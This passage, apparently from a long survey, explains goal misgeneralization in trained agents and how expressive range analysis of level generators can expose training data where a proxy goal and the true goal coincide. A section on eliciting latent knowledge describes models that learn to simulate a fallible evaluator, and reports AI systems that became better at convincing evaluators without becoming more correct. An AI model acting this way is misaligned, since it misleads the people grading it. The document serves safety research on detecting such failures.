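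The theorem also has no converse, so an α above ε doesn't guarantee safety. The policies in the theory can treat every level separately, so one of them could fetch the cheese in every training level and run to the corner in all the others. It would get a perfect training score at any value of α. Dismissing such a policy requires an assumption about how networks generalize. Results from CoinRun give that assumption some support. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of training levels, their agents ran past it far less often in the test. Theory alone can rule the policy out only if training limits the worst loss over every possible level, which a second theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues addresses.

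### Levels that developers can't build or can't score

So far the remedy for a low α has been to add distinguishing levels. This works only if developers can build them and reward the agent correctly in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both, but acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations.

Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, suggests that the choice of environments matters a lot. More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well.

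Observing an agent in new environments can greatly narrow down what its rewards could be. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer build any environment from a fixed set of states and watch an optimal agent in it. They prove that a few such experiments can identify the agent's rewards, except for their units and zero point. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Any two sets of rewards that differ by more than this make different behaviour optimal in some environment. An agent that is indifferent to everything is an exception, because any behaviour is optimal for it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reach a similar conclusion for agents that keep some randomness in their actions, if the observer sees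 them in sufficiently different environments.

In principle, a developer who could build any level could almost always find one that separates two goals. Real developers have less freedom, and Amin and Singh find that ambiguity can remain when the observer has to choose from a limited set of environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for some kinds of training data, every true reward function has an alternative that is indistinguishable from it in training. This alternative can assign any reward wherever the deployment environment responds differently to the agent's actions.

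### Goals that no training level can separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including on questions that its developers can't check. Under their definition of *goal-environment ambiguity*, a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same optimal policies in every distribution available for training. The second goal is *substantially divergent* from the first if, in some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. They prove that if the training environment is ambiguous in this way, and the training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training, it may output one that pursues the second goal in new situations.

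Ambiguity is slightly stricter than the case of α = 0. It requires both goals to have the same optimal policies, whereas a non-distinguishing level only requires the proxy's optimal policies to be among the true goal's. The definition is also less useful when distinguishing levels are rare. A single one in a million draws would end the ambiguity, because a perfect agent would have to get that level right, but it would hardly affect a real agent. The definition also gives no number for "very badly", whereas the other theory has C. Friedl and colleagues add a kind of goal that better coverage can't rule out.

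Their example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" lead to the same answer on every training example. They lead to different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

Adding such code to the training set won't fix the problem if the same engineer labels it, because the labels will be wrong and the reward will favour imitating the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent capable enough to be optimal under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such an agent may simulate the evaluator but need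 not. Adding levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, without a reliable way to score them, can therefore make it certain that the agent will simulate the evaluator, when before it was only possible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The report classes this as a badly specified goal rather than goal misgeneralization, but training on more questions of the same kind, graded by the same people, would have reinforced the behavior.

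Better evaluators help up to a point. Developers could plant bugs in the code themselves, so that they know the right labels and can separate the truth from the engineer's opinion. The model could still learn to predict whatever the new grading process would reward, which differs from the truth wherever that process fails. This problem doesn't arise in the cheese maze, because the program calculates the reward from the cheese's actual position. In the code example, predicting the truth and predicting the grade lead to the same answer on every item that the graders get right, and the reward favors the wrong goal on every item where the answers differ. An agent that seeks reward for its own sake poses the same problem.

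The impossibility result applies to training methods that evaluate an agent only by its behaviour and don't favour any agent over others that are equally capable. Real training does favour some agents, as the experiment with the dish showed, and it might happen to favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also suggest basing feedback on what researchers can learn about a model's internal workings, an approach their proof doesn't cover.

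## How expressive range analysis works

To estimate what share of training levels separate the intended goal from a proxy, a developer has to find out what the generator makes and how often. Game designers have a similar problem. A generator that makes tens of thousands of levels in minutes is no use to them if most of the levels are effectively the same, and nobody can look through them all. Smith and Whitehead introduced expressive range analysis in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (2010). Researchers usually presented a generator by showing a few of its levels, but Smith and Whitehead wanted to show the whole range of levels it tends to produce, including its biases.

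Expressive range analysis was developed for designers, not people training AI agents. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) surveys 86 systems and lists expressive range analysis and usefulness for training an agent as separate ways to judge a generator. Plotting levels to anticipate what an agent will learn is a new use of the method.

### The procedure

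The analysis has four steps:

1. Choose metrics, which are numbers that a program can compute from any level.
2. Run the generator many times and score every level.
3. Plot the scores as a two-dimensional histogram, with one metric on each axis. A grid divides the plot into cells, and each cell's colour shows how many levels fell into it.
4. Change the generator's settings, repeat the process and see how the plot moves.

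Smith and Whitehead recommend metrics that describe a whole level and are *emergent*, meaning that they result from how the generator works and aren't among its settings. Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis write in the textbook chapter *Evaluating content generators* that if a generator has a difficulty setting, plotting difficulty can only confirm that the setting works. *Danesh* (Cook, Gow and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of treasure. The amount of treasure in a level follows directly from the setting that controls it, but how close the treasure lies to enemies and traps depends on several parts of the generator at once, so it is more interesting to measure.

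This is good advice for a designer looking for surprises, but it could mislead someone checking for goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun program set the coin's position directly, always putting it at the end of the level, so a researcher who followed the rule strictly would have had no reason to plot it.

There is no fixed sample size. Shaker and colleagues suggest generating larger and larger samples until the plot stops changing. But people mostly notice changes in the dense parts of a plot, so it can seem to have stopped changing before the rarest kinds of level have appeared. The colour scale can also hide rare levels. Some of Smith and Whitehead's plots use a scale from 0 to 200 levels, on which a cell with one level looks almost exactly like an empty one. A logarithmic scale keeps such cells visible.

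### Two metrics for a platform game

Smith and Whitehead tried the method on their own generator, Launchpad, which makes levels for two-dimensional platform games like Super Mario World. Launchpad builds each section of a level from a rhythm, a timed series of player actions such as three short hops. It replaces each action with a piece of level that requires it, using a model of how the player moves to ensure the level can be completed. It then joins the sections with small resting platforms.

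*Linearity* measures how closely the platforms follow a straight line. A program fits a line through the midpoints of the n platforms by linear regression and takes the average vertical distance from it:

(1/n) × Σ |actual height − height on the line|

It then rescales the results to run from 0 (highly linear) to 1 (highly non-linear). Launchpad's levels rarely scored above 0.7.

*Leniency* measures how forgiving a level is, and its scale also runs backwards, with higher scores for less forgiving levels. Each component has a score based on the authors' intuition:

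| Component | Score |
|---|---|
| Gap, enemy or fall | +1 |
| Spring, or a "stomper" that the player has to wait for | +0.5 |
| Moving platform | −0.5 |
| Jump with no gap | −1 |

Smith and Whitehead avoid calling this difficulty because difficulty is subjective and depends on the order of the components. Their plots show leniency from −1 to 1, so the example below averages the component scores.

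Take an invented level with five evenly spaced platforms at heights 3, 1, 5, 5 and 6. The best-fitting line rises by one unit per platform:

| Platform | Height | Height on the line | Distance | Component on the way to the next platform | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Fall | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Spring | +0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Gap | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Jump with no gap | −1 |
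| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | | |

The distances add up to 4 and average 0.8. If the rescaling divides by 4, the level's linearity is 0.2. The four component scores add up to 1.5, so the level's leniency is 0.375. The level is fairly linear and somewhat unforgiving, and these two scores place it at one point on the plot.

Reducing levels to metrics loses a lot of information. For example, a flat corridor and a steady staircase both have a linearity of 0. The choice of metrics limits what any such analysis can find, as Mawhorter and Mawhorter (2026) point out in *Metrics for Exploration Games*.

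### A bias that nobody intended

Smith and Whitehead generated 10,000 levels with all components weighted equally and every type of rhythm in use. The plot showed a slight bias towards unforgiving levels, probably because more of the available components are unforgiving. It also showed a clear bias towards linear levels, which they had not expected.

They traced this to a rule they had added late in development. Early levels lacked the repeated patterns common in commercial games, so they made Launchpad slightly more likely to reuse a component it had just chosen. As a side effect, one jump to a higher platform tended to follow another, and the platforms lined up.

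A small preference for repetition can make uniform sections much more common. Suppose a section has six steps, each equally likely to go up or down. All six go the same way about 3% of the time. If each step after the first instead has a 60% chance of copying the one before, this rises to about 8%.

The results of changing the settings support this explanation. Longer and denser rhythms contain more actions, so the rule can apply more often, and these rhythms did produce more linear levels. But the rule can't fully explain the bias, because evenly spaced rhythms gave a wide spread of levels with no sharp peak, while two types of uneven rhythm contributed heavily to the bias. Smith and Whitehead suspect that uneven rhythms leave too little time for some jumps, which excludes components such as springs. They don't report a run with the repetition rule switched off, which would have tested the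 explanation directly.

The rule changed how often Launchpad generated each kind of level without removing any kind entirely, which is worrying for someone training an agent. If the levels that distinguish two goals happened to be the irregular ones, a late cosmetic change like this could make them too rare for training to correct a wrong goal. Smith and Whitehead had written the generator themselves and still needed the plot to notice the shift. A developer could make the same plot after every change to a generator with little effort.

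Launchpad never makes a level in which the player has to turn around or choose between paths. Smith and Whitehead knew this from the design of the algorithm. The plot did not show it, because levels of every linearity and leniency share the limitation. An agent trained on such levels could learn to keep going forward, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right.

### What quality tests remove

Launchpad also makes many candidate levels and uses two tests to pick the best. The tests measure how far a level strays from a path the designer drew and how far its mix of components is from the mix the designer asked for. Smith and Whitehead left these tests out of the analysis above, then applied them to the same 10,000 levels. Only about 100 levels had good scores under the thresholds they chose.

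Filtering for closeness to a straight path left highly linear levels, as expected. Filtering by the mix of components left levels with a good range of both linearity and leniency. This second filter must have reduced the variety of component mixes, since it selects for a particular one, but that doesn't show on these two axes.

A developer who discards unsolvable or badly made training levels applies the same kind of filter. The agent sees only the levels that pass, so a plot of the generator's raw output doesn't show the distribution it trains on. Suppose 5% of generated levels are distinguishing, and a quality test passes 1% of the other levels but only 0.1% of the distinguishing ones, perhaps because they look odd. Of a million generated levels, 50 distinguishing ones and 9,500 others pass. The share of distinguishing levels falls from 5% to about 0.5%, which can happen even when the test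 works as intended.

Filtering also increases the computation the analysis requires. At Launchpad's pass rate, a developer would have to generate about a million levels to plot 10,000 that the agent might encounter.

### More than two metrics

A histogram with two axes can't show a third metric. *Expanding Expressive Range* (Summerville, 2018) introduced *corner plots* to show more metrics at once. A corner plot is a triangular grid of small plots. Each plot on the diagonal shows the distribution of one metric, and each of the others shows a pair of metrics. Seven metrics make 21 pairs, which still fit on a page.

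In the keys-and-chests game, the gap in the training levels was in the ratio of keys to chests. A plot of keys against chests would show every training level on the same side of the line where the two counts are equal. A researcher could notice this without thinking of the ratio in advance, as long as they included both counts.

Patterns that involve three features may still not show up in the grid. For example, a generator might make levels in which the coin is on the left or the right, the agent starts on the left or the right, and a monster appears exactly when the two are on opposite sides. If the coin and the agent are each equally likely to be on either side, independently of each other, then all four combinations of any two features are equally common, and every plot in the grid looks even. Yet an agent could succeed in every level without looking for the coin, by crossing to the other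 side when it sees a monster and staying put when it doesn't.

Boucher, Smith and Telliel, in *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems*, sort the many variants of the method and propose extending it to generative AI.

### Exploring the settings automatically

Danesh, the tool that Cook and colleagues describe, is a plug-in for the game-development program Unity. The user marks the generator, its settings and some metrics in the code, and Danesh then runs the analysis automatically, on 500 levels by default. Hovering over a point on the plot shows the level it represents, so a user can see what makes an outlier unusual. Danesh can also generate ten times as many levels, each with new random settings, to give an idea of what the generator could produce under any settings, not just the current ones.

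Danesh also measures how one setting affects one metric, by generating 250 levels at each of several values of the setting. Cook and colleagues demonstrate this on a generator of cave maps, using a setting that controls how likely each square is to start solid. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 changed the average density of the caves much less than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4, and raising it above 0.5 made no difference. If a developer chose values evenly between 0 and 1 to get varied training levels, about half of the levels would be caves of the same density. Settings can also interact, and Danesh can plot the effect of two at a time as a surface.

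If the user sets target values for the metrics, Danesh can search for generator settings that produce levels matching them on average. The search doesn't constrain how much the levels vary, so it may return a generator with a lot of variation or almost none. A user who asked for an average coin position in the middle of the level could get a generator that always puts the coin there.

Danesh can also search the code for numbers that affect the output but that nobody has marked as settings. On the team's example generators, it found every setting they had marked by hand and one that surprised them. Launchpad's preference for repetition was such a number. It wasn't among the settings users could change, so adjusting those couldn't have isolated it.

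### Setting a few examples against the whole range

Ordinary expressive range analysis needs hundreds or thousands of samples, which is impractical when a person has to help make each one. Kreminski, Karth and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces via Expressive Range Coverage Analysis*, deal with this by plotting a small set of examples on top of a large one. They studied Redactionist, a program that helps people make a poem by deleting most of the words in a text. From one paragraph, it can make 57,195 different poems. Four people made ten poems each, and the team marked these 40 on histograms of the full set. (What "coverage" means in the method's name is how much of the program's range its users reach.)

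The 40 poems were spread across most of the range but tended to fall outside its densest parts, and each person's poems formed a cluster. The four people also wrote the paper, so their poems show little about typical users. They chose the metrics only after writing the poems, to avoid steering the results.

The technique could help developers who have many generated levels and few real ones. A company with 40 recorded customer requests could mark them on a plot of 10,000 generated tasks. If several fell where the plot was nearly empty, the company would know that its training set had few examples of situations that had already come up. If all 40 fell in well-filled areas, the company would learn less, because real and generated tasks can have the same scores and still differ in ways nobody measured.

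### Measuring one step of a pipeline

Smith and Whitehead had to infer which part of Launchpad caused the bias. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (Hervé, Withington and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that measures the effect of a single step by comparing the same level before and after it. The team applied this method, called generative shift analysis, to entries from a Minecraft competition in which programs build settlements on existing maps.

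Each point on their plot is a place in a level where a player could stand. For each place, they computed 13 metrics of what a player could see or reach from there, such as the size of the visible area and the longest line of sight. They reduced the 13 metrics to two axes with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of metrics that vary most across the sample. The two axes kept about 65% of the variation. The team then drew an arrow from each place's position on the plot before the settlement to its position afterwards. They used the longest arrows to find the places that had changed most, which they could then inspect in the game.

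The test covered only two of the 20 settlement programs and 2% of locations, but a developer could use the same comparison for any step that edits finished levels. Measurements taken from inside a level are also closer to what an agent experiences than a score for the whole level.

Combining the metrics automatically saves the researcher from having to pick two, but it has drawbacks. Hervé and colleagues warn that two places can have nearly identical arrows after completely different changes. A worse problem for goal misgeneralization is that a feature with the same value throughout the sample contributes nothing to either axis, even though a proxy goal can depend on it. In an analysis of the CoinRun training levels alone, the position of the coin would have dropped out.

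### What an empty cell means

The empty parts of a plot are easier to interpret if we separate the levels that one algorithm can generate from all imaginable levels. In a tutorial described in *Exploring the value of randomness in procedural generation* (McAloon, 2019), Mike Cook, one of Danesh's developers, calls the first set the *generative space* and the second the *possibility space*. Kreminski and colleagues, however, use "possibility space" for what a single generator can make.

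The two sets can differ greatly in size. A five-by-five maze has 40 places for a wall between neighbouring cells, and each can be filled or open, which gives about 1.1 trillion arrangements. The maze program described earlier can make only about one in 2,000 of them, because it never makes a maze with a loop or a sealed room.

Its mazes also always have exactly 16 of these walls, because joining 25 cells with no spare routes takes 24 openings. On a plot of wall counts, every level would fall at 16, and the plot would be equally blank at 10 and 41. A maze with 10 walls is possible even though this program never makes one, so that gap could matter because the agent might later meet such a maze. The gap at 41 doesn't matter because no maze can have that many walls.

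An empty cell may also mean that the sample was too small. If a kind of level has not appeared in 500 random draws, it could still make up as much as 0.6% of the generator's output, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 draws without one, the limit falls to 0.03%. In a training run of a million levels, 0.03% would be 300 levels, which might be enough to affect what the agent learns.

Danesh's random settings help show whether a gap depends on how the generator is configured. If a region stays empty across all of them, Cook and colleagues take this to suggest that no adjustment will fill it. The evidence is weaker for levels that need a narrow combination of settings, since 5,000 draws may miss it. A different generator may still be able to make levels in a region that no setting of this one can fill.

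### Filling the plot cell by cell

Bazzaz and Cooper (2025), in *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, take a more direct approach and try to generate a level for each cell. They cut Super Mario Bros. levels into 2,302 overlapping segments, each 20 tiles wide and 14 high, and plotted them by density (the number of tiles that aren't background) and difficulty (the number of tiles with enemies or hazards). They made new segments with a constraint solver, a program that searches for an arrangement satisfying exact conditions. The conditions were the density and difficulty of the chosen cell and rules, learned from the original levels, about which tiles can go near each other.

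Their program repeatedly picks one of the cells with the fewest levels and tries to make another level there. It stops returning to a cell once the cell has 10 levels or an attempt fails. They ran it for 12 hours with each of three sets of rules, and allowed 15 minutes per attempt:

| Rules about neighbouring tiles | Attempts | Successful | Failed | Timed out | Average time for a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
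| Strictest | 200 | 177 | 2 | 21 | 150 seconds |
| Intermediate | 294 | 282 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 seconds |
| Loosest | 315 | 313 | 2 | 0 | 1 second |

A failure means the solver found that no level could meet all the conditions for a cell, while a time-out means it stopped before settling whether one could. With the strictest rules, 21 of the 23 unsuccessful attempts were time-outs, so many of the cells that stayed empty may have undiscovered levels. Even a failure only rules out levels that obey the chosen rules about neighbouring tiles, and looser rules may allow one.

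Bazzaz and Cooper also ran the solver without specifying a density or difficulty. The resulting levels covered much less of the plot, and each set of rules tended to cover a different area. The solver could therefore easily produce levels for many of the cells that random generation left empty. However, the looser rules that made filling these cells quick also allowed more unusual structures.

The method fills gaps and also changes how often different kinds of levels appear. With a limit of 10 levels per cell, a combination that random generation would almost never produce can become as common as any other. Bazzaz and Cooper suggest using this to assemble more varied training data for generative models, though they did not train anything on their levels. The method is easy to apply to metrics that count tiles, but they expect linearity to be harder to turn into a condition for the solver.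 The distance from the cheese to the corner of a maze should be simple enough. A developer who suspected that an agent might learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese could ask for equal numbers of levels at every distance, so the cheese would be in the corner in only a small share of them.

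## Choosing measurements that can separate a goal from its proxy

Suppose a researcher had run expressive range analysis on the CoinRun generator before anyone trained an agent on its levels. The obvious metrics for a platform game are linearity and leniency, and the levels would probably have varied widely on both. But neither metric depends on the distance from the coin to the end wall, so the researcher would not have seen that this distance was constant, which let agents learn to run right, however many levels they sampled. If they had plotted the distance on one axis, all the points would have fallen on a line.

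Researchers seldom explain why they chose the metrics they plot. Withington and Tokarchuk (2023), in *The Right Variety*, note that most studies either reuse metrics from earlier work, often linearity and leniency, or plot every available pair. Even familiar names can mislead, because studies define them differently. One team defines leniency as the number of rewards in a level minus the number of enemies, while another defines it as an average difficulty over every point of the level. In one dungeon design tool, linearity is the number of paths between doors.

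Two generators can also match on all the usual metrics and still differ in a way that matters to players. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015) asked 37 people to play and rate one level from each of four generators. Two of the generators built levels from small pieces, one arranging them so that difficulty rose to a peak and then fell, and the other so that difficulty varied at random. These two had very similar average scores on all four metrics the team computed, but players found the levels from one of them significantly more enjoyable. The leniency metric was only weakly correlated with players' difficulty ratings.

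In *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, Rabii and Cook (2023) call the dependence on hand-written metrics a major weakness of this kind of analysis, because writing useful metrics takes a deep understanding of the particular game. To anticipate goal misgeneralization, a developer also needs some idea of what an agent might learn by mistake.

### Three criteria for a pair of metrics

Withington and Tokarchuk propose three ways to score a pair of metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

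The first is *fitness independence*, which means that good levels are spread evenly over the plot. They measure a level's quality as the share of it that a standard Mario-playing program completes. To compute the score, they divide the plot into a 20-by-20 grid, average the quality of the levels in each cell, and then average across all the cells. Empty cells and cells full of bad levels both lower the score.

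The second is *mutual independence*. If one metric largely determines the other, the second axis adds little information, and much of the plot is out of reach for any generator. For metrics A and B, the score is

1 − |ρ(A, B)|

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if ranking the levels by A puts them in the same order as ranking them by B, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

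The third criterion is how well the pair captures variation in the other metrics on the researcher's list. For each other metric C, the researcher takes the larger of |ρ(A, C)| and |ρ(B, C)|, then averages the results. If there are three other metrics and the larger correlations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the pair scores 0.6. If the score is high, levels that are spread out on the plot probably vary in other ways too, but if it is low, they could be nearly identical on a third metric.

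Withington and Tokarchuk tested the criteria on 9,000 Mario levels from nine generators and 15 from the original game. They computed 18 metrics, half from the layout and half from how the Mario-playing program moved through the level, which gave 153 pairs. The table shows four of these pairs, with their ranks out of 153 in brackets. Density here is the number of places where Mario can stand, divided by the level's length.

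| Pair of metrics | Fitness independence | Mutual independence | Other variety captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and average height of Mario's path | 0.496 (3) | 0.985 (3) | 0.551 (39) |
| Density and number of pipes | 0.365 (26) | 0.947 (20) | 0.574 (22) |
| Empty tiles and longest jump | 0.056 (153) | 0.997 (1) | 0.583 (17) |
| Empty tiles and number of jumps | 0.122 (133) | 0.465 (106) | 0.610 (1) |

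The first pair had the best average rank. The worst pair combined the number of solid tiles with the number of solid tiles that touch another one, which are nearly the same measurement. The criteria often conflicted, and the pair with the highest mutual independence came last on fitness independence. This was partly because one level had so many enemies that the program bounced along on top of them and stayed in the air for 148 frames, while no other level exceeded 62. Because the grid had to cover this outlier, all the other levels fell into fewer than half of its columns.

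The team also collected the five best pairs on each criterion and the five with the best average rank. Pairs that combined a layout metric with one taken from play filled 15 of these 20 places, although they make up only 81 of the 153 pairs. The team's version of linearity appeared in none of the 20. They warn that the pattern could be specific to these metrics and this game, but it is a good reason not to adopt linearity out of habit.

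### When a correlation is the warning

These criteria are meant for designers who want to understand a generator's variety. They can lead someone worried about a proxy goal to choose the wrong measurements.

The distance from the coin to the end wall is the same in every CoinRun training level. This metric can't rank the levels, so its correlation with other metrics is undefined and the second criterion can't be computed. A plot with this metric on one axis would fill at most one of the grid's 20 columns, which limits fitness independence to 0.05. A program that ranked metrics this way would therefore discard the one measurement that revealed the problem.

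Dropping one of two correlated metrics as redundant can hide a possible proxy goal. If a maze generator always puts the cheese on the dish, the cheese's row and the dish's row have a correlation of 1, so a designer might reasonably keep only one. But that correlation is a warning sign, because an agent trained on those mazes could learn to go to either object.

A correlation is suspicious if it holds in the training levels but needn't hold elsewhere. Some correlations are no cause for concern because they hold in every possible level. In a level of fixed size, for example, more solid tiles means fewer empty ones, so no generator can make a level that breaks this rule, and the agent will never meet one.

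A developer could find them by adapting the Mario test. Withington and Tokarchuk calculated correlations over the pooled output of all nine generators to approximate the whole range of possible Mario levels. A developer could calculate each correlation twice, once over a similarly broad pool and once over the training generator's levels alone. If two metrics have a correlation of 0.1 in the pool and 0.95 in the training levels, the link comes from the generator and not from the rules of the game. Withington and Tokarchuk acknowledge that developers rarely have nine generators for one game, but a crude program that scatters objects at random might be enough for the comparison.

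Spearman's correlation measures only how consistently one variable rises or falls as the other rises. Suppose a generator puts the key at the top of the level when the door is at either side, and at the bottom when the door is in the middle. An agent could use the door's position to predict roughly where the key is, yet the correlation between the door's horizontal position and the key's height could be close to zero.

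A developer who wants more diversity in general still has to choose which kinds to measure. *Expanding Horizons of Level Diversity via Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning* (2025) treats each diversity metric as a separate objective when training a generator, because different kinds of diversity can conflict.

### An audit of an imaginary maze generator

The following example is invented, though it borrows its rules from the cheese-and-dish game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching the dish. Each object can occupy any of ten positions. A developer samples 1,000 levels, unaware that the generator always puts the cheese on the dish, and makes a histogram for each object:

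| Position | Levels with the cheese there | Levels with the dish there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 108 | 108 |
| 4 | 91 | 91 |
| 5 | 99 | 99 |
| 6 | 105 | 105 |
| 7 | 94 | 94 |
| 8 | 101 | 101 |
| 9 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 93 | 93 |

Both histograms are nearly flat, with each object appearing about 100 times in every position, so neither histogram alone gives any reason for concern. The two sets of counts match at all ten positions, which would almost never happen if the objects were placed independently, but the match is easy to miss when the histograms are on separate charts.

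A joint table makes the problem obvious. Each row is a position of the cheese and each column a position of the dish:

| Cheese ↓ / Dish → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 103 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
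| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **7** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **8** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| **9** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |

Only 10 of the 100 combinations occur, and they are the ones in which going to the dish also gets the cheese. If the generator had placed the cheese and dish independently, each combination would have occurred about ten times, and the two would have been apart in about 900 of the 1,000 levels.

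The number of combinations that occur is a poor guide to the risk, however. Suppose the developer changes the generator so that the objects are apart in 1% of levels. About ten of the 1,000 levels would then lie off the diagonal, probably each in a different cell. The number of combinations would double from 10 to about 20, but a mouse that always ran to the dish would still succeed in 99% of levels. The total number of levels off the diagonal is a better guide.

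Joint tables also become too large to fill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes have 169 squares, so there are 28,561 combinations of cheese and dish positions. A sample of 10,000 levels would leave most of them empty even if the generator had no flaw. The distance between the cheese and the dish is easier to plot, and for the flawed generator it would be zero in every level.

### Counting the levels where a proxy loses

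Once a developer has a possible proxy in mind, the definition of a distinguishing level leads directly to a metric:

1. Write the true goal and each candidate proxy as a rule for awarding rewards.
2. Sample levels from the generator.
3. In each level, work out the best possible return under the true goal.
4. For each proxy, find the behaviour that serves the proxy best, and calculate its return under the true goal.
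5. Count the levels in which that behaviour falls short of the best possible return by more than a chosen amount.

For each proxy, the result is an estimate of the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution. In a maze where the shortest path to the cheese has d steps, the best possible return is γ^(d−1), which is about 0.93 when γ is 0.99 and the cheese is eight steps away. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so if the dish is five steps away in another direction, a mouse that pursues the dish earns nothing, 0.93 less than the best possible return.

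In the imaginary audit, an agent that always goes to the dish would lose in none of the 1,000 levels. If position 1 is the top left corner, an agent that always goes there would lose in up to 897 of them.

A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. The proxy's average regret over the sampled levels is more informative than the count because it reflects how much return each mistake loses. This average estimates how far an agent that followed the proxy would fall short of a perfect training score, and the developer can compare it with the tolerance ε in the theorem.

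Several behaviours can tie as best for the proxy, and a level is distinguishing if any of them does badly on the true goal. A solver usually returns only one of them, so if two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one passes through the cheese, the solver's arbitrary choice decides whether the level counts. The developer could count twice, breaking ties in favour of the true goal to get a lower figure and against it to get an upper one.

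The solver requires the most computation. For mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a standard algorithm that finds the shortest distance between every pair of squares, so checking a proxy for every location takes little extra computation. Other games are much harder to solve. In keys and chests, there are 21,600 orders of collection to compare with three keys, and there would be about 152 million with five.

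No program can calculate the best behaviour for most tasks on a website or in a software project, but a rougher version of the count may still work. In the example where every generated Airbnb task happened to list the cheapest match first, a short script could submit the first match to the grader in each of 10,000 tasks. If the script passed nearly every time, training on those tasks could do little to discourage a model from picking the first match. To run this check, the developer would need to know only that each task is solvable.

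### Proxies that nobody thinks to list

The count covers only the proxies on the list, and people are bad at guessing what a network will use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents learned to reach a yellow diamond in a maze. When the agents later had to choose between a red diamond and a yellow line, they tended to go to the line. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, and a careful person might have listed "go to yellow things" as a proxy.

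*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* examined the same behaviour in more than 1,000 agents, using a simplified version of the maze. The study concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal object through one of the image's three colour channels (red, green or blue), and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The agents' preferences could also change when the training was repeated with only the random numbers changed. Few people would have listed "go to whatever is bright in one colour channel" as a possible proxy, and someone who did would still not have known which channel to expect.

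A program could make a much longer list than a person would. In a maze of 169 squares, it could include "go to this square" for every square, "go to this kind of object" for every kind, and a rule for each colour channel. It could then report every rule that never loses in the sampled levels. This search would find the dish and the corner even if no one had suspected them. But more complicated rules quickly become too numerous, since 300 simple rules make 44,850 pairs. Many of the rules that fit the training levels would also be ones that no network is likely to learn, and the program would miss any proxy that involves a feature it cannot describe.

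### Measurements learned by a neural network

Another way to avoid writing a list is to take the measurements from a neural network. As a network processes a level, its layers produce long lists of numbers called *embeddings*. Levels with similar embeddings share something that the network has learned to detect.

In *Visualising Generative Spaces Using Convolutional Neural Network Embeddings*, Withington and Tokarchuk (2022) trained large and small image networks to predict several metrics from the layouts of levels in Mario and Boxoban, a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They then took the numbers from the layer before the final prediction, 1,000 in the large network and 64 in the small one, and compressed them to two axes with principal component analysis. For comparison, they also compressed the layouts directly.

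If the method works, levels that are far apart on the plot should also have very different metrics. The table shows the correlation between those two kinds of difference, averaged over five runs:

| Game and metric | Large network | Small network | No network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, empty space | 0.640 | 0.350 | 0.506 |
| Mario, linearity | 0.225 | 0.527 | 0.411 |
| Boxoban, empty space | 0.565 | 0.321 | 0.026 |
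| Boxoban, number of corridor squares | −0.004 | 0.014 | −0.073 |

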